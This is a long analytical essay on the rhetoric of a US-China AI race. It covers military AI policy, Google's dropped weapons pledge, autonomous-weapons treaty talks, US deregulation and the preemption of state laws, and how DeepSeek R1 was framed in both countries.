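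In the memo's best-known sentence, Hegseth asks the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment. Readers will naturally take the word in the AI researchers' sense, but in a large bureaucracy it could also mean agreement among offices, which would make the sentence a fairly ordinary complaint about red tape. On either reading, his general rule is that delay is a greater risk than error, and he gave no estimate of either risk. The rule covers both a chatbot for the department's three million staff and a project to build AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the sequence of steps that ends in an attack.

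A critic in Inkstick, a security policy magazine, objected that the strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts technology, not by how reliable the technology is. The objection is mostly fair, although Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact".

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 that orders security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. It also tells the Defense Department to update its policy on autonomous weapons.

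The letter and the memo contradict each other less than they seem to. If the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, the signers were describing what all states should agree to, and Hegseth was deciding what one state should do without an agreement. Somebody could consistently accept both positions, but would then build the weapons reluctantly and push hard for a treaty.

### Google's weapons pledge

The Pentagon's plan depends on companies willing to supply AI without imposing their own restrictions. Google had dropped one of the best-known of these restrictions eleven months earlier.

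Google's restriction on weapons work came from a dispute over Project Maven, in which the company developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and dozens resigned. In June 2018 Google promised not to design or deploy weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose "is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violates international norms.

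In February 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the Google executive James Manyika announced new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that "there's a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. "With that backdrop", Google would pursue work that would "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and whose benefits substantially outweighed its risks. The 2018 principles already contained versions of both tests. The new principles dropped the earlier flat promises about weapons and surveillance, and Hassabis and Manyika didn't mention the removal.

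Hassabis and Manyika described a competition for leadership in AI generally, and Google had been among the leaders for nearly seven years with the pledge in place. A better argument for dropping the pledge is that democratic countries need good AI for their defence, and companies able to provide it should not leave the job to others. Hassabis and Manyika came close to making this argument when they wrote that companies sharing democratic values should support national security. But they didn't name anything a democracy needed that the pledge had kept Google from providing, and the pledge had always allowed Google to help the military with cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

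Companies may change their minds, and Google said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned. But a promise not to build weapons matters mainly when there is pressure to build them. If competition is enough to cancel the promise, it protected people only while it was easy to keep. Human Rights Watch (2025) pointed out that employees could also cite the promise when they objected to a project.

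Hassabis had signed the 2015 letter, according to Future Timeline's *Autonomous weapons* (2015). His signature may be consistent with the 2025 announcement, because the signers wanted governments to ban a class of weapons and did not ask companies to refuse military work in the meantime. But the announcement does not call for such a ban.

### Whether "arms race" fits

In 2021, Scharre tested the phrase "arms race" against a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. Wallace counted a rivalry as an arms race only if two or more countries of roughly comparable strength, with closely linked foreign and defence policies, increased their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. The rivalry itself, rather than unrelated domestic causes, also had to drive the increase. Military spending normally grew 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms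 race it grew more than 10 percent, and sometimes as much as 25.

The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and closely linked policies, but Scharre found that AI spending was far too small to count as an arms race. One estimate put US military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. AI spending would have had to grow from $5 billion to $75 billion in a year to raise that budget by 10 percent on its own.

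The 2020 figure is out of date. Inkstick reports that the Army recently awarded one company, Salesforce, a $5.6 billion contract for AI-enabled systems. The contract covers ten years, and much of the money may pay for ordinary office software, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But the contract gives some idea of how the scale has changed.

Spending may also be the wrong thing to measure. A military could reorganize itself around AI by moving money from other programmes, with little change to its total budget. It can also rely on companies to pay for the research. Scharre acknowledged that counting private investment would make the spending total much larger, but said that most of it had nothing to do with weapons. An essay from CEPA, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that profit drives the competition and that the leading companies are not building weapons. That argument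 has been weaker since the Pentagon demanded the newest commercial models within a month of release.

Hegseth's claim is harder to reconcile with Wallace's condition about causes. He described the transformation of warfare as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in the American private sector, a domestic cause rather than a rival's build-up. He also wrote that the United States was already ahead. The unclassified text mentions "adversaries" and "the enemy" but names no country, so the public has no claim about a specific rival to check. The classified annex may contain such a claim.

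Scharre preferred to call the situation a security dilemma rather than an "AI arms race". He advised governments to avoid talk of an arms race because it could encourage other states to take shortcuts on testing and human control. He still thought the competition was dangerous, and feared what he called an "arms race in speed".

### The duty to protect citizens

The best moral argument for military AI is that a state has a duty to protect its citizens, whether or not there is an arms race in Wallace's sense. Citizens pay taxes and give up the right to raise armies, so they depend on the state for protection. A pacifist may choose to die rather than kill, but a government that made this choice for a whole country would be abandoning people who never agreed to it. If an enemy is likely to have weapons that human soldiers cannot stop, the government has a duty to find another way to stop those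 weapons.

Scharre quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asking in 2016 how the United States should respond if "our competitors go to Terminators" and these machines make decisions faster than people can, "even if they're bad". Militaries already leave some decisions to machines for the sake of speed. Ships and bases use automatic defences against incoming missiles because a person could not react in time, and a navy that refused to install them would be failing its sailors. Scharre did not think that the risks of military AI were a reason for unilateral disarmament.

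However, the duty to protect people requires defences that work, and rushed development can produce ones that fail. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure from a funding deadline, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 American service members. The pressure to rush arose here without a foreign rival, and officials who invoke one add to such pressure.

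The chance that the country will need a weapon while it is still being tested also matters. Suppose that testing takes six months and that the chance of war in any year is 4 percent. The chance that war comes during testing, leaving soldiers without the weapon, is then about 2 percent. If the military skips the tests, any flaw they would have found is present every time soldiers use the weapon, until somebody fixes it. Hegseth could reply that weapons also deter enemies in peacetime, and that soldiers often find flaws faster than testers do. Both points have some force, but the second is a poor reason to release weapons early, even though it is a good reason to release office software early.

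### Civilians and countries outside the contest

Many of the people a faulty weapon might kill live outside the state that is arming, and the argument so far has covered only that state's citizens and soldiers. Human Rights Watch warns that militaries using AI often rely on incomplete or faulty data, which increases the danger to civilians. Hegseth's memo doesn't mention foreign civilians, though the phrase "any lawful use" keeps in force the laws of war, which protect them.

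A government's special duty to its own people explains why it buys air defences for its own cities first, but that duty does not by itself permit the government to make itself safer by putting outsiders in more danger. A man under fire may shoot back, but he may not shoot blindly into a crowd to save the time it takes to aim. A state that skips tests of an autonomous weapon to save time does something similar if most of the people at risk from the weapon's errors are foreigners.

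These people's lack of consent does not settle the matter. Nobody consents to another country's defence policy, and the laws of war permit some expected harm to civilians if it is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Outsiders can still reasonably demand that the state count the danger to them when it compares the risks of speed and delay, and that they have some say in the rules.

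Countries far from any fighting are also at risk. Cheap weapons spread, as the 2015 signers warned, so a militia could use a design that great powers developed to compete with each other. An accident between two of those powers could start a war that draws in other countries. The competitors can end up worse off too. Scharre recalls that in the First World War Germany developed and used chemical weapons partly out of fear of French work on poison gas, and that soldiers on both sides suffered while neither side gained much.

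On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that showed broad support for international controls on AI weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Some of these countries may well be developing military AI themselves, so the vote is better evidence that they want common rules than that they refuse to compete in an arms race.

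### When speed decides

A respectable case for giving machines more control in war is that soldiers get tired, frightened and vengeful, and a machine that made fewer mistakes could save civilians as well as troops. But that would be a reason to use the machine even if no rival existed. The argument from rivalry would also justify automation when the machine's judgement is worse than a human's. In Work's example, the machines win because they are fast, although their decisions may be bad.

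If both sides reason this way, each removes people from more and more decisions to keep up with the other, and neither gains a lasting advantage. Some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. Forces could then act before political leaders had decided anything, and the leaders might be unable to end a war that neither side wanted. It would also be harder to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing, because nobody would have chosen the target. Hegseth has not ordered the military to go this far, and the memo contains nothing about removing people from decisions to fire. But officials tend to improve what their superiors measure, and he did order the military to measure how fast it deploys AI and how fast it operates.

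Scharre compares this with the stock market, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that stop trading when prices move too quickly. Every trader has to obey them, so nobody loses by slowing down. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on such limits themselves.

### The UN talks in late 2026

The main forum for such an agreement is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states in favour. According to Løvold, they had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft treaty by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant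 committee, proposed 30 days over two years instead.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, which could block a mandate because the CCW decides by consensus. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The members gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument", but put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate and repeated its call for binding rules.

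The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Both positions are hard to reconcile with the claim that a state needs these weapons only because its rivals may get them. A state with only that reason should want a binding agreement more than any other state, provided it could trust its rivals to keep it.

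Trust is a serious obstacle to a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could let a drone that used to wait for human orders fire on its own. A government could reasonably refuse to sign a treaty that only honest states would obey, but that is a much weaker reason for refusing to negotiate, because governments use negotiations to work out what inspections they would accept. If the United States or Russia would keep autonomous weapons even after its rivals had verifiably given them up, it has another reason for wanting them and should have to defend that reason instead.

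## The US plan to win the AI race and the argument against regulation

In July 2025, six months before Hegseth's memo, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), a strategy for a race that was as much about commerce as about war. The plan ordered federal agencies to remove rules that hold back American AI companies. Companies and politicians had already cited the race with China to oppose a safety bill in California, and they later cited it to oppose state AI laws in general.

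### What the plan counts as winning

According to the plan's introduction, whoever builds the biggest AI ecosystem will win the power to set the world's AI standards, along with "broad economic and military benefits". The three officials who signed the introduction also promised new drugs, new materials and the reading of ancient scrolls.

Most of these benefits come from AI itself and don't depend on winning the race. A new drug would help American patients whether a laboratory in Boston or in Shanghai discovered it. Being ahead brings a country smaller benefits, namely extra profits, some military advantage, and influence over the technical standards that other countries adopt.

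The officials compared the contest to the space race but named no event that would end it. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and a signer, called winning "non-negotiable" in a White House (2025) press release and said the goal was a world that "continues to run on American technology". Transformer reports that David Sacks, another signer and then the White House's AI adviser, described victory in nearly the same words. By that measure the United States was already winning in 2025, but the race can never end, because customers can always switch to a Chinese product.

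People accept risks in an emergency that they would not accept permanently. If the public has to accept weaker protection until the race is over, and the race has no end, then the public will be less protected permanently.

### The rules it removes

On his first day in office, Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which required some safety reporting. The plan went further by telling agencies to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". It told the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, to review the investigations it had opened under Biden and seek changes to past orders that burdened AI innovation. It also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and to give less where those rules might make the funding less effective.

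The recommendations in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, include exemptions from environmental review for data centres and faster permits under the clean air and water laws. The connection to a race is clear because data centres need a lot of electricity, and the White House pointed out that China has expanded its grid quickly while American capacity has stagnated.

The plan also recommends that the government delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. It is much harder to see why winning requires this. The guide is voluntary, so deleting the references does not get a model built any sooner. The White House gave free speech as its reason, which, whatever its merits, has nothing to do with China.

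The plan includes some safety measures. It supports research into how frontier systems work, which it calls "poorly understood", as well as better testing methods and preparation for AI failures. It also says that the federal government should not interfere with states that pass "prudent laws". But the safety measures mostly fund research and guidance, and they do not require companies to test a model before releasing it.

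### SB 1047 and OpenAI's proposals

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Transformer describes as the first US proposal to require AI companies to test powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The warning would have come true only if the tests had delayed American companies by more than their lead over Chinese ones, or driven them out of the business. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

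OpenAI made a broader version of the argument in March 2025, when the White House was collecting suggestions for its plan. The company warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", a line the law professor Gilad Abiri quotes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. OpenAI said that a patchwork of state rules risked "bogging down innovation" and undermining American leadership, and proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government instead. Google also asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

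OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. It used China to argue for building data centres faster, increasing the government's use of AI, and loosening copyright limits on the text and images companies use to train their models.

The race argument for the copyright proposal can leave out compensation for writers. If American companies really would fall behind without free use of copyrighted books, the country would have a reason to make the books available, but not to make the writers bear the cost. When a government takes a farmer's land for a railway, it pays the farmer, however badly the country needs the railway.

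### The campaign against state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year halt on state AI regulation as part of a large tax bill. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who said the United States was in a race with China and that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Supporters later cut the halt to five years, but the Senate left it out of the bill on 1 July. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cites an estimate by the consumer group Public Citizen that the halt would have blocked at least 200 state laws, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving cars. A ban on deepfakes does little to delay a company training a frontier model, so the race could justify blocking only some of these laws.

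In November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders then tried to put a ten-year block on state AI laws into the annual defence bill, but dropped it in early December after others in their party objected, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025).

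Trump issued an executive order later that month. The attorney general quoted it in the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo that created a team of lawyers to challenge state laws. In the order, Trump argued that American leadership in AI would promote "dominance across many domains" and that companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation". He also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. He singled out only Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

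### Where federal override stands

The order did not cancel any state law. Those laws stay in force unless someone challenges them successfully, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains. Congress could override them but had not done so by early December 2026.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national AI law and asked Congress to pass one by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the White House wanted Congress to override state laws on developers' liability without creating a new federal regulator. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state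 laws* (2026).

By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that combined an override with new federal duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that under the draft, AI companies would owe the public a duty of care and the government could block unsafe models. But Congress was still far from a consensus and Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

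In April 2026 the administration also joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against the Colorado law. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, a claim that does not depend on China. Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. There may be good legal objections to that ban, but it seems unlikely to give China the lead in AI.

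The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) found that states were still increasing their regulation of AI six months after the order.

### When the loss is a market

A government that fears military defeat is trying to protect its people's lives and self-government, which nobody can restore after a defeat. A country whose companies lose market share loses income and jobs. These losses can be severe, but a government can compensate workers, and a company can win customers back. A risk to the public that would be reasonable to take to prevent an invasion may therefore be unreasonable to take to prevent a fall in sales.

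The gains and risks also go to different people. Shareholders gain first when an AI company keeps its lead. The public gains too, through jobs, taxes and better products, but the harm to a woman whose face appears in a fake nude picture has little to do with her share of those benefits. If a Chinese company sells a better or cheaper product, its American customers gain while its American competitors lose, unless the product is a security risk.

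Governments commonly respond to foreign competitors that skip safety checks by requiring the checks of everyone who sells in the country. A food company cannot stop testing for bacteria just because a foreign rival does not test, and the rival has to test too if it wants to sell there. This approach does not protect American companies in other countries' markets, where the rival may still be cheaper, but it greatly weakens the claim that domestic rules must favour foreign companies.

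The White House could reply that economic losses lead to military ones, because AI companies' profits pay for research and the Pentagon wants the newest commercial models. That connection is real, but a rule weakens the military this way only if it costs American companies enough sales to weaken their research, and if the weaker research would matter in a war. Anyone who calls every AI rule a threat to national security assumes that both will happen.

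Influence over standards is a different kind of prize, and its moral value depends on what the standards contain. The White House accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. If those standards made it easier to track dissidents, blocking them would protect people in many countries and justify some sacrifice. But the reason for blocking them would be the surveillance, so it would apply equally if an American company proposed the same standards.

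### The argument in premises

The speakers in these campaigns rarely set out the whole argument. It has to be something like this:

1. Regulation slows American AI companies down.
2. If they slow down, the United States will lose its lead.
3. Losing the lead would cost more than the regulation would save.

If all three are true of a given rule, the government has a strong reason not to adopt it. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes this argument, as do Arbel and Tokson. Abiri accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation would achieve it, while Arbel and Tokson also reject the description of AI as a race.

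### Whether rules slow companies down

Some rules clearly impose high costs on businesses. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Small banks suffered most, and many stopped offering some kinds of loans.

But he also gives examples of rules that sped things up. In Britain, the financial regulator lets new companies test products under supervision in a "sandbox", which cut the time they needed for authorization by 40 percent. In the United States, the drug regulator's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress began reforming the process in 1992.

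These examples are weaker than Abiri suggests. The British sandbox eases the ordinary process for a chosen group of companies, and the Action Plan itself recommends sandboxes for AI. The drug reviews show that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but they don't show that companies would be slower without a regulator. The examples do refute the claim that oversight always holds companies back substantially, and an argument against regulation in general depends on that claim.

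The plan itself contains some of the best evidence that clear rules could help AI companies. The White House wrote that slow adoption, especially in large organizations, is what limits the benefits of AI. It listed complex regulation among the causes, along with distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards." A hospital that does not know who is liable for an AI system's mistakes may well wait to buy one, so a clear rule could help the companies that sell such systems.

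Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's order by saying that it had "hamstrung American AI companies" and that China would "obviously not" do the same. Abiri points out that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. The Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. China's rules are largely about political control of content, so they are not a model for safety regulation, but any disadvantage from such delays in the race falls on China as well.

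### Whether the lead can last

According to figures that Abiri cites, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. American companies had about ten times as much computing capacity as Chinese companies, and private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Through early 2025, then, a large advantage in resources did not preserve a large advantage in performance. The United States had very little AI regulation, so heavy regulation cannot explain why the gap narrowed.

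Arbel and Tokson give recent examples of how a lead in AI can shrink. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train a model on a rival's answers. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

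This evidence is consistent with the second premise and in one respect supports it. A four-month lead is easier to lose than a four-year one, so a rule that delays American companies by several months might put them behind. The leaks weaken the third premise more, because a lead is worth less if rivals can close it within a few months by copying.

Leaks can also keep a delay from shrinking the leader's lead. Suppose Chinese companies follow each American release four months later, mostly by copying it. If a law requires a month of tests, the American model and the copy both come out a month later, and the lead is still four months. The delay does reduce the lead to the extent that Chinese companies make their own discoveries, so its effect depends on how much they copy. Speakers who complain of Chinese copying seldom take this into account.

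Some technological leads last for decades because the technology is so difficult to manufacture. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They also consider whether AI that improves itself could turn a short lead into a long one. They doubt that it would, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. If this forecast is wrong, their case against the race becomes much weaker.

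### What losing the lead would cost

The third premise depends on how much a rule would raise the chance of the United States losing its lead in AI. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that if America falls behind China on AI "we will fall behind everywhere". Even if he is right, a single rule is very unlikely to decide whether America falls behind.

Suppose the lead in AI is worth $1 trillion to the United States, and a testing law would raise the chance of losing it by a tenth of a percentage point. The law's expected cost is $1 trillion × 0.001, or $1 billion, so it is worth having if it prevents more than $1 billion of harm. A speaker who weighs the full $1 trillion against the law's benefits overstates its expected cost a thousandfold.

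The burdens of a hundred such laws would add up, as a defender of the plan might say, but so would their benefits. If each law is worth its burden, the hundred together are too, unless they make each other harder to comply with, for example by giving companies contradictory instructions.

The calculation would change if the lead were worth far more than $1 trillion, as it might be if the first country to build AGI could dominate all the others. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer. Officials who take that view have to argue from the value of exports, standards and ordinary military strength, where gains and losses are finite, rather than from the enormous stakes of AGI.

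Rules can also protect a lead. Arbel and Tokson say that American AI companies often have inadequate defences against state-sponsored hackers. A law that made them improve their security would cost money and might slow them down, but it could stop China from stealing the models they are racing to build. Abiri adds that if a dangerous capability will spread within months, removing safeguards means that adversaries will soon have it too. He goes too far when he writes that deregulation "guarantees" that companies will deploy systems they cannot control, since companies might test their systems voluntarily. But he is right that a short lead brings only a temporary benefit and that some of the risks taken to get it are permanent.

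The plan may have made safety rules harder to pass in China as well. Transformer reports that at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House released the plan, a Chinese participant said its opening line made things very difficult for people in China arguing for guardrails. If so, the American policy is partly responsible for the lack of rules in China that is supposed to justify it.

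### The case for one national standard

The best argument for overriding state laws is that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for small companies. Two states might define a high-risk system differently and require different tests for it. A large company can hire lawyers in every state, while a start-up may have to avoid some states, so differing laws can protect the largest companies from competition.

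*Beyond the Space Race*, an essay from the Stimson Center, a think tank, rejects the idea that anyone can win an AI race, but still counts America's fragmented rules as an obstacle to offering other countries a coherent approach. Another argument against separate state rules is democratic. Companies often find it easiest to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, so California's legislature can end up making rules for people in Ohio, who cannot vote in California.

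The cost of state AI rules is uncertain. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that a ten-year pause on these rules starting in 2026 would save the federal government $600 billion, as S&P Global (2025) reports. Even if the estimate is right, the savings have to be weighed against the harm the rules would have prevented.

These arguments don't depend on competition with China, since conflicting rules would be wasteful even if the United States were the only country with AI. They also support replacing fifty state standards with a single federal one, as the Senate draft of September 2026 would do, rather than removing standards altogether. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of an industry-funded political committee, supports overriding state laws even without new federal protections for consumers, according to TechCrunch's *The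 race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. Its director argues that existing laws against fraud and defective products are enough, and that courts can deal with problems as they arise.

That is a reasonable approach to harms that a court can put right. It works less well if a disaster causes more damage than any company could pay for, or if Congress also adopts the White House's proposal to shield developers from some lawsuits, because people would then have no rule to prevent the harm and no remedy afterwards.

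The case for setting international standards is also better than critics of the race tend to admit. Once hospitals and ministries have built their services on one country's AI, changing supplier is expensive, and a hostile government could use that dependence to spy on them or pressure them. The White House wants to export complete packages of American chips, models and software so that allies do not have to rely on China. Those allies might reasonably prefer to depend on the United States, or on neither country.

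But deregulation is an odd way to win influence over standards, because a country with no standard of its own has little for others to copy. The European Union hopes to set a global benchmark for AI safety by repeating the success of its privacy law, according to the Stimson Center essay, though its strict rules may struggle to keep pace with the technology.

### Who promotes the race and what they gain

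The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. A 2026 Transformer investigation describes this and many similar cases. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive has argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political committee, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda.

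Some of the officials who wrote the policy had worked for AI companies or firms that invest in them. Michael Kratsios, who signed the Action Plan with Rubio and Sacks, is a former managing director of Scale AI. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

The companies agree that the United States must beat China but disagree about how, and each tends to favor policies that suit its business. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world and has called limits on chip exports "misguided". Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter limits. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

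Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks and formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded both people who spread the idea of a race to AGI and people who criticize it. Transformer disclosed that the foundation is its main funder. The foundation also funds the centre where the article's author works, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic. It funded CSET and the research organization RAND, which helped to shape the Biden administration's policy of restricting China's access to chips.

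### Interest as a reason to check

The claim that AI development is a race can be true even if the people making it profit from it. During the missile gap debate, the Army and Navy also had a stake in their estimates of Soviet missiles, but those estimates came closest to the truth.

A speaker's interest affects how strong their statement is as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain law would make the country lose its lead, and a lobbyist then says that it would. If the lobbyist was 90 percent likely to say so whether or not it was true, the listener should still put the chance at 50 percent. The chance would fall only if lobbyists were more likely to make the claim when it was false.

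The listener therefore needs evidence that does not depend on trusting the speaker. Some already exists. The measured gap between American and Chinese models helps show how much there is to lose, and Transformer found that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI. AI companies hold much of the rest. A company that says a testing law would let China win should be able to name a model the law would have delayed and estimate the delay in weeks.

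## DeepSeek: how the United States and China described the same model

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1, which came close to the best American models, apparently with far less computing power. American politicians called it a warning that China might overtake the United States, while Chinese state media celebrated it as proof that China already had. Unequal access to the facts cannot explain why the descriptions differed so much, because DeepSeek let anyone download the model and test it.

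### The Sputnik comparison

American markets took a week to react. On Monday 27 January the chip-maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. It was the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Investors feared that efficient models would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

Marc Andreessen, whose firm had campaigned against California's safety bill, wrote that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." In *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*, Steidler quotes this remark along with President Trump's more relaxed reaction that R1 was a "positive" development, but also "a wakeup call for our industries".

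In *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech to the Senate on a Monday, Schumer (2025) said people were calling "today's announcement" a Sputnik moment. But DeepSeek had announced R1 a week earlier, and the news that Monday was the fall in share prices. In a longer speech the next day, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he said R1 was nothing compared with what would happen if China won the race to "the ultimate goal of AGI".

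R1 was good evidence for Schumer's claim that China was catching up. It was much weaker evidence that China's government was trying to build AGI, and no evidence that everything depended on who built it first. He moved from the first claim to the others within a few sentences, and the comparison with Sputnik made this easier. But R1 came from a private company that gave it away, so American firms could use it immediately, whereas the Soviet state built Sputnik and kept it. Sputnik also helped convince Americans of a missile gap that did not exist, which is a reason to be cautious about such alarms.

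### The celebration in China

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described R1 with a phrase meaning "arrival out of nowhere" and wrote that it had put China in the lead. Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, found that state-linked and pro-China accounts were spreading similar stories about the threat to American dominance. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that one Chinese fund manager thought DeepSeek's rise made China a global leader in AI, and that another said it had raised confidence at home and caused panic among American companies.

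According to Stanford HAI, keen analysts had followed DeepSeek from early on, and AI scientists around the world already knew some of its methods, so R1 was not a complete surprise. But describing it as a sudden leap suited both Xinhua, which wanted a triumph, and American politicians, who wanted Congress to act. Their agreement that China had leapt ahead, or nearly had, is therefore weak evidence that it did.

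Some Chinese writers described a rivalry over how to develop AI and for whom, rather than a race. An editorial in the *Beijing Cultural Review*, which ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* translates, presented DeepSeek as a "human-centered" alternative to an American approach driven by technology investors. A country could win this kind of rivalry without being first.

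### Four readings of a chip

In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) study what people wrote about DeepSeek in the months after R1's release. They compare official American texts, Chinese state media, and discussions on the American forum Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. They look for three themes (national sovereignty, the scale of computing, and openness) and trace how writers connected each one to a physical thing, such as a chip or a data centre.

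The physical object associated with sovereignty was the Nvidia H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained its model. Nvidia had reduced the chip's specifications so that it could sell the H800 in China under US export controls. Liu and Widder summarize the dominant reading in each group of texts as follows.

| Texts | What the chip meant |
| --- | --- |
| US government | A chokepoint that leaks |
| Reddit | Nvidia's stock price |
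| Xinhua's website | A blockade that failed |
| Zhihu | China's continuing dependence on Nvidia's software |

In a report, a House of Representatives committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the export controls and asked whether banned chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua's writers concluded from the same hardware that the controls could not hold Chinese AI back and only forced Chinese firms to innovate. Engineers on Zhihu also cheered DeepSeek, but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running code on its chips.

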